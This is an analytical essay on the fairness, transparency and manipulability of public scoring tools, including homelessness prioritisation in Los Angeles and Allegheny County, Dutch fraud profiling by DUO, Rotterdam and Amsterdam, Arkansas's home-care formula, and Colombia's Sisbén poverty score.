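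A group might score lower on a questionnaire because it really is at less risk, so lower scores alone don't prove that the questionnaire is unfair. To test for unfairness, the CESTTRR team took everyone who came to harm and averaged 1 − p, where p is the risk implied by the person's score. Someone with a predicted risk of 0.6 who ends up in hospital counts as 0.4 of a miss. This average, the miss rate, was 54% for white people and about 60% for black people, so the VI-SPDAT was more likely to overlook black people who were in danger.

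Rehn found a similar pattern in Utah, where people of colour got lower scores than white people, yet had one of the highest rates of return to shelters when they didn't get housing. Men, older people and veterans also scored lower, despite often facing higher risk.

A new questionnaire may not make scoring fairer. In *Examining Housing Prioritization Scores through an Intersectional and Critical Race Theory Framework*, Fackler, Joseph-McCatty and colleagues (2026) studied a replacement, the Housing Prioritization Tool, in a Midwestern city. White applicants averaged 25.85 points and black applicants 21.01, and black women scored lowest of all. Men scored higher than women, the reverse of the pattern in Utah. The study compared scores but didn't check who later came to harm, so it can't show which group the tool treated wrongly.

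OrgCode announced in December 2020 that communities should phase out the VI-SPDAT questionnaire. OrgCode had intended it to help communities choose whom to assess in more depth, but nobody knows how many did the longer assessments.

### Seattle tries one rule after another

King County, which includes Seattle, had stopped ranking people by VI-SPDAT score two months earlier. KCRHA, the county's homelessness authority, objects in *Coordinated Entry Assessments* (2025) that the questions were invasive and that the tool perpetuated racial inequity.

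During the pandemic the county used medical records, instead of the interview, to find the homeless people most likely to die or become seriously ill from COVID-19. In April 2023 it switched to a much simpler rule and ranked people mainly by how long they said they had been homeless this time. The next priority was survivors fleeing violence, followed by people sleeping outdoors.

By June 2025, KCRHA was listing the faults of this rule too. It relied on people's own accounts, ignored pregnancy and poorly reflected risks such as age and illness. Although the rule had only one main question, KCRHA also listed a "lack of equity" among its faults. The same complaint was one reason the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire with dozens of questions, had been dropped.

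KCRHA decided it needed an assessment after all. It planned to try a short version of a tool from DESC, a local shelter provider, and hoped eventually to return to administrative records, which it considers less invasive. In September 2025 its focus group was still gathering information on tools from Austin, Portland, southern Nevada and elsewhere, according to KCRHA's *Coordinated Entry Updates* (2025).

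This history can't show which method was fairest, because the county changed its data, its goal and the length of its questions all at once.

### Los Angeles keeps the questions and changes the points

The CESTTRR project was a more careful attempt to repair the VI-SPDAT. Its researchers used people's existing answers and fitted new point values to predict recorded harms, which raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.64.

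The fitted points were more accurate but still missed people of colour in danger more often than white people, so the researchers adjusted them until the miss rates were nearly equal. The gap in miss rates between black and white people fell from 5.9 percentage points under the VI-SPDAT to 0.7, and the gap between Latino and white people fell from 3.2 to 0.2. The adjustment reduced the AUC to 0.60. Of the tenth of people with the highest scores, 57% came to harm, compared with 49% under the VI-SPDAT.

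Nine questions were enough for these results, but the homeless people, caseworkers and officials who advised the project thought nine left out too much. The final version has 19. The ten added questions let the advisers include subjects they cared about and made little difference to accuracy or to the racial gaps.

Most of the answers are worth one point, but anyone the police have held for more than 24 hours in the past six months gets five. That makes statistical sense, because the harms include going to jail. It also means the tool partly measures policing. If the police detain black people more readily, this question would help close the gap in scores without identifying who most needs a home.

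The advisers then reworded most of the questions to make them clearer and less distressing. In a pilot with 49 homeless people, 90% thought the new tool gave a good picture of their experience of homelessness. But the accuracy figures come from answers to the old wording. The team expects people to be more open with the new questions, which could raise scores and make the recommended cutoff of 17 points too low.

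The cutoff also affects fairness. Both accuracy and racial balance worsened at thresholds below 17 points. In the old records, only about 5% of people would have reached 17, and about 45% of them were black. Yet black people had received 51% of the permanent supportive housing in those years, because eligibility rules, clients' preferences and other factors also influenced who got a home.

The questions and points are public, so an applicant could recompute a score. The city was still examining the system in late 2025, when the Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025) proposed asking officials to report on the CESTTRR research. By April 2026 local agencies were training staff to use a 19-item tool that replaces the VI-SPDAT for adults, according to the notice for the *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026). This is almost certainly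 the CESTTRR tool, since it has the same length and purpose.

### Allegheny County skips the interview

Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT in August 2020 with a predictive model that takes most of its information from county databases. In 2019 the county had assessed more than 2,000 households for about 800 places. The VI-SPDAT interview could take 45 minutes and, as in Los Angeles, many people answered intimate questions and did not get a place.

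The current version, from August 2025, uses four random forests. Each predicts one outcome over the next year: a stay in a psychiatric hospital, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, or a return to a shelter or contact with street outreach workers. The developers considered nearly 800 facts about health care, criminal charges, child welfare, benefits and past homelessness, and each forest uses between 115 and 172 of them. The county converts each forest's prediction into points and adds them up, with the homelessness prediction counting for half the total. This last step is a four-line scorecard, but an applicant can't see how the forests make the predictions that go into it.

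The developers trained the forests on people who hadn't received housing, because they wanted to predict what would happen without it. But this left out many of the people at highest risk, since the county tries to house them first. To compensate, the developers gave more weight to unhoused people who resembled the housed ones. The usual weight is 1/(1 − e), where e is the chance that a person with similar records would get housing. An unhoused person who had an 80% chance counts as five people, while one who had a 20% chance counts as 1.25. The method works only if the records capture the reasons some people got housing and others didn't.

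About 5% of applicants have too little history in the county's records for a reliable score. The county wrote an alternative questionnaire for them, using the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted jail, hospital stays and emergency visits. This also tests what the old questions could achieve with new weights. The table compares AUCs from the county's FAQs and the department's methodology report, *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026).

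| Outcome | VI-SPDAT | Refitted questionnaire | Model's combined score | Separate forest for this outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Jail booking | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Four or more emergency visits | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Further homelessness | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The refitted questionnaire probably used a separate formula for each of the first three outcomes, so the last column is the fairest comparison. By that comparison, people's own answers predicted hospital stays and emergency visits about as well as the county's records did. The answers were much worse at predicting jail, which the county can look up in its own files. The figures come from different years, so they aren't strictly comparable. The questionnaire also still has about 30 questions, so it isn't a short scorecard.

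The bottom row has more to do with the choice of prediction target than with model complexity. The first version of the opaque model wasn't built to predict homelessness, and its AUC for that outcome was 0.54, no better than the refitted questionnaire's. It rose to 0.68 when the developers added a forest to predict homelessness. The department also reports in *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* that most shelter residents leave on their own within weeks. A system that can't identify the others will give some of its places to people who would soon have found housing anyway.

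Changing the target also shifted priority toward men. Their share of the single people with the top score rose from 68% to 77%, because 38% of men and 26% of women became homeless again within a year. The racial mix hardly changed.

### Equal scores, unequal places

*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) examines how the first version of the Allegheny model affected racial equality, using 6,542 assessments of single adults from 2018 to 2022. One author had led the model's development.

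The scores became more even. Under the VI-SPDAT, white clients averaged 8.4 points and black clients 7.5. After the switch, white clients averaged 6.6 on the model's ten-point scale and black clients 7.1. But white clients were still more likely to enrol in a housing programme. Before the switch, 17.6% of white clients and 14.5% of black clients enrolled, compared with 23.3% and 19.5% afterwards.

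Much of the remaining gap appeared among people who took the alternative questionnaire. White clients were twice as likely as black clients to take it, partly because the county had poorer records on them. Staff then used whichever of a person's two scores was higher. Among those who took the questionnaire, 30.0% of white clients and 15.4% of black clients enrolled. Where staff relied on the model's score, white and black clients enrolled at similar rates.

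Only 399 people took the questionnaire, and eligibility rules explain some of the difference. White clients were more likely to have been homeless for a long time or to have a disability, both of which can qualify people for certain programmes. The pandemic also changed who applied and how many places were available. The study is therefore weak evidence that the questionnaire caused the gap, but good evidence that equalising a model's scores may not equalise who gets help. The county claims in *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* that the model has improved equity in the allocation of housing, which goes further than this evidence allows.

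The county has published methodology reports, an outside audit, its reply to the audit and the alternative questions. These are unusually informative, but they don't let an applicant recompute a score. The county's documents also conflict on whether the model uses race. The FAQs say it doesn't, but the methodology report, published the same month, lists race and ethnicity among the 30 demographic facts the developers considered, and the homelessness forest uses 29 of them. Either the list is wrong or the FAQs are, and an outsider would need to see the model's inputs to find out which.

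### Where the unfairness came from

The racial gap in Los Angeles is hard to attribute to simplicity, because the CESTTRR tool is shorter than the VI-SPDAT but was more accurate and fairer on the same people's answers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem that simplicity creates inequity may not apply to scorecards like these.

Untested points seem to be a bigger cause, at least of the poor predictions. In both places, researchers got much better results from VI-SPDAT answers once they fitted the points to later outcomes. Publishing every point and the reasons for it would not have shown OrgCode that the total was barely better than chance. But fitting the points wasn't enough to make the Los Angeles tool fair, since the racial gap closed only when the researchers made closing it a goal.

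The bias comes partly from the questions. When most of them ask about problems that white applicants are more likely to report, giving every section equal points will favour white applicants. New weights can correct some of this, but they can't account for a need that nobody asked about or that an applicant was afraid to mention. Agencies can use administrative records instead of asking applicants about sensitive problems, but these records cover some people much better than others.

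Scarcity can make an existing difference in scores matter more. If VI-SPDAT scores in Allegheny County followed normal distributions with the averages and spreads that Cheng and colleagues report, about 61% of white clients and 50% of black clients would score 8 or more, a ratio of 1.2. If there were only enough homes for people scoring 12 or more, 16% of white clients and 5% of black clients would qualify, a ratio of nearly 3. The real gap in enrolment was much smaller, because the county doesn't fill places by score alone.

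None of these projects isolated the effect of simplicity. The CESTTRR team trained a random forest with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.60 for the scorecard, but gave it about 100 inputs, including county records. Better data may explain some of the gain, as in the Catalan prison study. Moon and Guha (2024) reviewed 57 papers on algorithms for homelessness services and found that only nine examined fairness or bias.

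Allegheny County could run the missing comparison with the data it already has. It would fit a ten-line scorecard and a random forest to the same records and outcomes, then check what share of black people in need and what share of white people in need each model would reach with 800 places. If the scorecard had the larger racial gap, its simplicity would be at least part of the cause. If the gaps were about the same, the county should look at its records and its choice of outcomes. Repeating the test with questionnaire answers would show how much the gap depends on the questions, and repeating it with 400 or 1,600 places would show how much it depends on scarcity. The county would also have to track who moves in, because under its first model black clients had slightly higher scores than white clients and still got fewer of the places.

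## Whether errors in a readable tool are found and corrected

Rudin and other supporters of readable models expect people to notice a bad rule and get it changed. Experts in the prosecutor's office did this with Jung and colleagues' bail scorecard, helping the researchers remove doubtful lines before any judge used it. Outside a research project, somebody has to look at the rule without being asked, know what to look for and have the power to change it.

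The Netherlands is an unusually good test case because three of its public bodies used very different tools to choose whom to check for fraud or error, and outsiders later examined all three.

| | DUO, student grants | Rotterdam, welfare | Amsterdam, welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | education, age, distance from parents | 315 facts | 15 facts |
| How the score is formed | points from a table, multiplied by a factor | 500 boosted decision trees | a curve for each input, added up |
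| Used on real cases | 2012 to 2023 | 2017 to 2021 | a few months in 2023 |
| Who exposed or tested the bias | journalists, then outside auditors | the city and its auditors, then journalists | the city, then journalists |
| What happened next | repayments and damages | the city shelved the model | caseworkers took over again |

### DUO's three questions

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than those who live at home. DUO, the agency that pays it, wanted to catch students who had registered at an address where they didn't live, so it gave every recipient a score:

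risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃).

R₁ depends on the type of education and ranges from 1.2 for basic vocational courses to 0.8 for university. R₂ comes from a table of ages and distances from the parents' home. R₃ adds at most 30 points, with the most going to older students who moved to their current address in their teens. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk and 80 or more as very high.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) print all the tables in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, so anyone can recalculate a score. For example, two 22-year-olds who have lived 4 km from their parents since they were 18 each get 65 points for R₂ and 5 for R₃. The one on a basic vocational course scores 1.2 × 70 = 84, a very high risk, while the one at university scores 0.8 × 70 = 56, a medium risk.

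The formula does not refer to ethnicity or nationality. Yet in 2014 it rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, according to Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). The Dutch non-profit, which DUO had hired to examine the profile, traced the difference mainly to two inputs, because students with a non-European migration background were more likely to take vocational courses and to live near their parents.

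Holstege and colleagues reached the same result with a different method. They used software to cluster students by only the three inputs and the risk ratings. In the cluster with the most high-risk ratings, DUO had rated 50% of students as high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. In the cluster with the fewest, the figures were 3% and 10%.

The agency could have defended these inputs if they had clearly predicted misuse. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) tested them on two random samples of students, 387 from 2014 and 293 from 2017. It found support for using distance, at least in some bands, but not enough support for using education or age. The samples contained only about 14 and 11 cases of misuse, so the test could easily have missed a real pattern.

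DUO staff had chosen the profile's criteria around 2010 from experience and common sense. They set the weights using data on 934 students, but nobody recorded how they had picked those students or why the weights were right. Neither the criteria nor the weights came with a justification that an outsider could check.

### How staff made the bias worse

After the scoring, DUO employees went through the list for each region, usually starting at the top, and chose students for home visits. They chose students with a non-European background 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Even among students with a high-risk rating, the ratio was 5.5.

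Their instructions probably explain part of this. Employees were supposed to look out for students living near their parents, although distance was already part of the score. They also skipped student houses, where visits were difficult and had turned up little misuse. And the lists showed students' names. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but according to an official report quoted in Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, DUO already knew in 2010 that employees mainly picked vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for visits.

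Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong. In 2014, 38.9% of the system's checks found misuse, compared with 3.6% in the random sample. Algorithm Audit couldn't tell whether misuse was more common among students with a migration background, because DUO had checked them much more often and the random samples were too small.

### Public for eleven years

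DUO's criteria were made public in letters to parliament from 2012 and in court judgments soon afterwards. But Algorithm Audit found no evidence that members of parliament, government auditors, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned DUO that the criteria might be biased.

That finding needs a small correction. Hofland, in *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling*, reports that two lawyers raised suspicions in 2020 and 2021 and that a student with a Turkish background filed a complaint in 2021. But these warnings came at least eight years after the criteria became public, and they concerned the checks rather than the arithmetic. DUO had also reviewed the profile after the childcare benefits scandal and concluded that it didn't discriminate directly, but seems not to have asked whether it did so indirectly.

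A student who recomputed a score would have found it correct. The problem was which students got high scores, and no student could see that from one calculation. Appeals had the same limitation, because each one was about whether a particular person lived at a particular address. To see the pattern, someone had to count the objectors by background. In the four years Algorithm Audit examined, between 79% and 85% of the students who objected had a non-European background, and DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin.

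Journalists did something similar in 2023 when they asked lawyers about their clients in these cases and learned that 367 of 376 had a migration background. The education minister soon stopped DUO from using the profile. Measuring the bias took almost another year, since DUO doesn't record students' backgrounds and had to wait for group totals from the national statistics office.

The correction has been slow and expensive. The government apologised in March 2024 and decided that November to reverse all the financial penalties it had imposed since 2012. LINDA's *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug* reports a budget of €61 million for more than 10,000 students. The ministry considered the evidence unlawful in every case, so even students who had broken the rules will get their money back. According to DUO's *Stand van de uitvoering OCW 2026* (2026), the agency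 finished analysing the roughly 10,000 files in the summer of 2025. Boomsma's parliamentary motion of April 2026, *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, notes that the government also plans to pay €2,000 in damages to students it had fined.

### Rotterdam's 500 trees

Rotterdam's model was far harder to read. The city used it to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Its inputs included age, languages and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The model combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, to produce a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year.

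Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, needed nearly two years to get the model and the other material for its tests. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but accidentally left real records, without names, in the code behind some charts it sent. The journalists made two copies of these records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the cutoff for the riskiest tenth.

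Other inputs had larger effects. When the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor, about 2.2 times as many people exceeded the cutoff as when they set it to good. When they changed several facts at once, records describing a migrant mother were more than five times as likely to exceed the cutoff as records describing a single Dutch man.

An auditor can therefore find bias in an opaque model without understanding its trees, as long as someone provides the model and suitable records. The journalists couldn't tell from the experiment how often the model was wrong about each group, because they didn't know who had broken the rules.

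They also found a flaw that reading the trees would not have exposed. Age was the most important input, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27. They made up 0.4% of the records, compared with about 7% of the city's welfare recipients. A scorecard fitted to the same records would have had the same weakness.

Rotterdam put the model on hold in 2021, two years before the journalists published, though some later accounts credit them with ending it. According to a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center, outside auditors had found that some of the data risked producing biased results and that residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own assessments had also found bias, and that changing the inputs four times hadn't removed it. Yet the model's code included a ready-made test for whether it flagged too many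 people from particular groups, and the city confirmed that it hadn't used the test.

### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

In 2019, the year the childcare benefits scandal came to light, Amsterdam started designing Smart Check, a model to screen new welfare applications and pick out those that deserved an investigation. The city wanted to show that such a tool could be fair. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit people at home, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong.

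Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, an additive model that can also account for pairs of inputs. Staff could see how much someone's assets, past benefits or number of addresses had contributed to the score. An application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode.

Before using the model on real cases, the city tested it on old applications and had experts check the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports later published results for the first version, and whether the model appears fair in them depends heavily on how fairness is defined.

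| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The measures conflict because experts had judged a larger share of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating. The city chose the second measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations.

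To narrow the gap, the developers gave less weight in training to past non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications hadn't. They did the opposite for Western applicants. This removed most of the difference between the two groups on the old applications.

### Why the pilot ended

The city then ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The model flagged more people than the city wanted and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

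The cutoff was probably part of the problem. Investigators had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations. But Lighthouse Reports couldn't explain why the bias had changed direction, so the readable curves evidently didn't settle that question.

The gap may be partly due to chance. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women, a difference that could easily arise by chance in a pilot of this size. If the model wrongly flagged a much larger share of applicants, chance would be a less convincing explanation.

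The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the project's manager wanted about another year of testing. The city official in charge of social affairs stopped the project in November 2023, and later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

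Amsterdam found the problem within months because the city had planned to test for it. But its tests covered only some groups, and parents were not among them. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag parents, and that the reweighting had widened this gap.

Stopping the model did not remove the bias from the process either, because Amsterdam has gone back to using caseworkers. The city had tested them, which few agencies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A committee representing welfare recipients had opposed Smart Check from the start, and one member said they had always thought the existing system discriminated as well.

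Even the public record was not corrected. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, marks the tool as out of use, but the version last changed in September 2025 still contained the claims that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff did.

### What reading a formula can reveal

The simplest of the three tools stayed in use longest. The three cases suggest that publishing a short rule is not enough to get it corrected. They are too few to show that simplicity delays correction, especially since the childcare benefits scandal broke while DUO and Rotterdam were using their tools and made Dutch officials much more alert to bias.

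In all three cases, people established the bias by comparing outcomes across groups. A readable formula helped afterwards, when they needed to explain it. Once Algorithm Audit had the group totals for DUO, it could identify which inputs were responsible, and anyone can check its reasoning against a table of points. By contrast, explaining Rotterdam's scores took an experiment for each of 315 inputs.

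Readers can also spot a suspicious input before a tool goes into use. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that examining the categories in Rotterdam's model would have revealed its biases in advance. Rotterdam's audit office did single out fluency in Dutch. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients persuaded the city to drop age as an input and use fewer inputs overall. A plain list of inputs was enough to raise these objections, and an agency can publish one for an opaque classifier too.

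The problem with DUO's inputs was harder to see. One of them, distance from the parents' home, singles out migrant families, but recognising this takes some knowledge of Dutch cities and schools, or a table from the statistics office. Distance seems an obvious thing to ask about when the suspected offence is secretly living with one's parents.

In 2026, a Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism made the more radical recommendation that the government stop profiling people with data and check everyone or a random selection instead, as Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports. At the 2014 rates, finding 100 cases of misuse would take about 2,800 random checks, compared with about 260 checks under DUO's old process. The commission replies that random checks lower the risk of having to compensate people later.

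As a compromise, an agency could reserve some checks for a random sample every year. If the sample were much larger than the ones DUO took, it would give the agency a fair measure of how common misuse is in each group. DUO is developing a new selection system, and the education minister has promised to submit it to an independent review before anyone uses it.

### A formula that Arkansas kept out of sight

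In 2016 Arkansas began using a formula to set how many hours of home care disabled people received. Nurses had previously decided this using their own judgement. The American Prospect reported that the formula cut thousands of hours of care.

A nurse filled in a long questionnaire, and software used some of the answers to place each person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed allowance of hours. Someone with the rules and enough time could have worked out the result by hand. As with COMPAS, secrecy prevented recipients from doing this, because the state told them the outcome without showing them how it had reached it.

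People noticed the cuts at once because they lost help with tasks such as washing and getting out of bed. Their lawyers had to go to court to learn how the formula worked. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the litigation exposed mistakes in the software, including one in how it handled cerebral palsy that had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours of help.

The courts objected to the secrecy rather than to the formula's complexity. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal court found that the state had violated recipients' right to due process because its letters didn't adequately explain the cuts. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order barring the state from using the formula on the people who had sued, because they were likely to show that the state had adopted it without giving the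 public proper notice. A lower court struck down the rule the following year.

Publishing the formula would probably have helped much more in Arkansas than it did with DUO. A coding mistake gives someone the wrong answer, which that person or a lawyer can prove by redoing the calculation. DUO's calculations were correct, so redoing them revealed no error. Supporters of auditable models have a good case when the danger is a miscalculation or a wrong entry in someone's file. A readable formula does little against unequal treatment of groups until somebody collects the results by group.

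### What European law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result.

Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell the person affected how far changes in their personal data would have changed the result. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

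None of this requires a simple model. An agency with an opaque classifier can enter a different income for someone, run the model again and report how the score changed. Rudin considers such explanations incomplete, but the Court appears willing to accept them. A scorecard makes the duty easier to meet because its calculation is also the explanation.

This right also applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. The Court ruled in 2023 that producing a score can count as an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. The right might not have applied to Smart Check, because an employee was supposed to review each flagged application and other staff made the final decision.

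Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements, including for some decisions in which people take part. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or basic rights. The Act's high-risk uses include assessing whether people are eligible for public benefits. An agency can explain a system's role even if the system is not simple.

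A hand-made profile may fall outside the AI Act, because the Act's preamble says that the definition of AI shouldn't cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. It is debatable how this would apply to DUO's profile, whose weights are partly based on data. Holstege and colleagues list the Act among the laws that prohibit this type of profiling.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 also gave agencies more time to prepare. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before then.

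A right to an explanation would have done little to expose DUO. The agency could have given a student a true and easily understood explanation: "you are 18, you take a vocational course and you live 800 metres from your parents". The Dutch data protection authority instead asked whether DUO had good reasons for treating students differently, a test that applies equally to a scorecard and an opaque classifier. DataGuidance reports that the authority found no objective justification for the risk factors and ruled that DUO had broken the GDPR.

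### Scoring rules as public rules

Some lawyers and researchers in the United States think agencies should have to consult the public before adopting certain decision tools. Federal agencies must usually announce a binding rule and invite comments before it takes effect. The data scientist Eli Talbert argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (2026) that software can bind officials just as firmly, without anyone announcing a change.

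One of Talbert's examples is the tool that immigration officials use when deciding whether to detain people. The immigration agency removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Another example is the software that disability examiners must use when they assess claims for the Social Security Administration. It sets which questions they answer and in what order, and produces the official explanation that a judge later reads. If the software leaves no room for a legally valid argument, the judge won't see that argument or know why it is missing.

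Talbert would apply the requirement to a tool if officials must use it for decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests, it limits how they can reason, and its output becomes part of the record that courts review. Agencies would have to disclose the main design choices and consider whether major changes need public comment. They wouldn't have to publish the source code or use a simple model, and minor changes to thresholds or screens would be exempt.

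The Arkansas cases show that a similar requirement in state law can stop a formula. DUO's history suggests that people can also miss the problem when a formula is announced. Public comment would be more useful if the agency had to publish its reasons for each input and a test of the results by group, neither of which DUO had. An agency could meet that standard even with a complicated model.

In 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has been running a live test of a model that selects benefit claims for review. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, has examined an earlier model that the department uses on claims for advance payments. IMA (2026) considered the department's fairness assessment, a published transparency record, and reports by the national auditor and the data protection regulator. It was satisfied that the safeguards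 against unnecessary bias were effective. That decision covers only the advances model, so the newer one needs its own comparison of who gets picked for review and how often reviewers find nothing wrong.

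## Whether a published formula invites manipulation

Officials who keep a scoring formula secret often argue that people would lie if they knew which answers counted. Cash-transfer programmes in poorer countries provide some of the best evidence on this, because their staff often have to rely on what families say about how they live, and because Colombia released the formula for its poverty score while the system was in use.

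### Estimating poverty from floors and televisions

Where most people work informally, a government has no reliable record of incomes. It can instead use a proxy means test, like the questionnaire in the Ethiopian example, which estimates a household's consumption from facts that are easier to observe. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues report that at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests.

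Analysts first survey a few thousand households, recording what each one consumes, along with its possessions and other traits. A regression on these data estimates the average consumption Y of households with traits x, which *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) writes as μ(x) = E[Y | X = x]. The analysts turn the coefficients into points and choose a cutoff. Interviewers then ask all other households only a short list of questions about those traits.

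In an invented country, the poverty line is $3 per person per day. The regression predicts the natural logarithm of daily consumption per person as 0.5 plus whichever coefficients in the table apply. Dividing each coefficient by 0.1 gives its points.

| Trait | Coefficient | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No more than two children | 0.5 | 5 |
| Cement floor | 0.4 | 4 |
| Television | 0.3 | 3 |
| Head of household finished primary school | 0.2 | 2 |

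The formula predicts consumption of e^(0.5 + 0.5), or $2.72, for a household with 5 points and just over $3 for one with 6. The government therefore pays households with 5 points or fewer. A large family with a cement floor and a television scores 7 points and receives no money. If it moves the television to a neighbour's house before the interview, it scores 4 points and qualifies.

The economist Mark Schreiner's poverty scorecards are the simplest version of the method. Each has ten questions, on subjects such as family size and building materials, and the points add up to between 0 and 100. A field worker can add them up on paper, and a published table converts the total into the probability that the household is poor. Many charities and small lenders that use these scorecards only want to know what share of their clients are poor, so clients have less reason to lie than if a monthly payment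 depended on their answers.

### When Colombian officials learned the formula

Colombia's system, Sisbén, gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Municipal staff interviewed families at home, and software from the central government calculated the scores from their answers to about 24 questions. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, collected between 1994 and 2003.

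Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998, scores began to bunch just below 47, and the number of scores dropped sharply just above it. The drop grew steeper until 2003.

Camacho and Conover ruled out several explanations other than manipulation. They checked about 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the formula itself doesn't produce a jump at 47. They also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had much less reason to look poor, and found no jump. That makes the 1999 recession an unlikely cause.

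They roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equivalent to a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget.

Some of the evidence points to organised cheating by local officials, although families, interviewers, clerks and politicians could all have cheated. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose families had answers suspiciously similar to those of other families in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of respondents in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but their records had the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

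The jump at 47 was also larger in municipalities with close mayoral elections, but only in the six months before a vote. It was slightly smaller where more people read newspapers or where there were more community organisations.

In most cases, the recorded score matched the recorded answers, so the cheats had mainly changed the answers rather than the scores. An auditor who only recalculated the scores would have missed most of the fraud, just as recalculating a Dutch student's risk score would not have revealed DUO's bias.

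The timing strongly suggests that releasing the formula made cheating easier, but it doesn't isolate the effect. Every municipality got the formula, so there was no comparison group. Families were also learning that they needed a low score, when many had once thought an interview was enough. Politicians had also exploited that earlier belief, and interviews had surged before the elections of 1994 and 1997.

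This case is also a poor test of publishing a formula to everyone, because the government gave the formula to the officials who ran the interviews and processed the data, the people best placed to abuse it. Journalists and community groups might have caught some of the cheating if they could have checked the scores and the answers behind them.

### What secrecy achieved

Colombia began introducing a second version of Sisbén in 2003, with new questions and a secret formula. A 2010 policy note from the Universidad de los Andes concluded that this version had resisted manipulation better than the first. But the government had also built a national database, strengthened inspections and restricted interviews before elections, so the improvement can't be attributed to secrecy alone.

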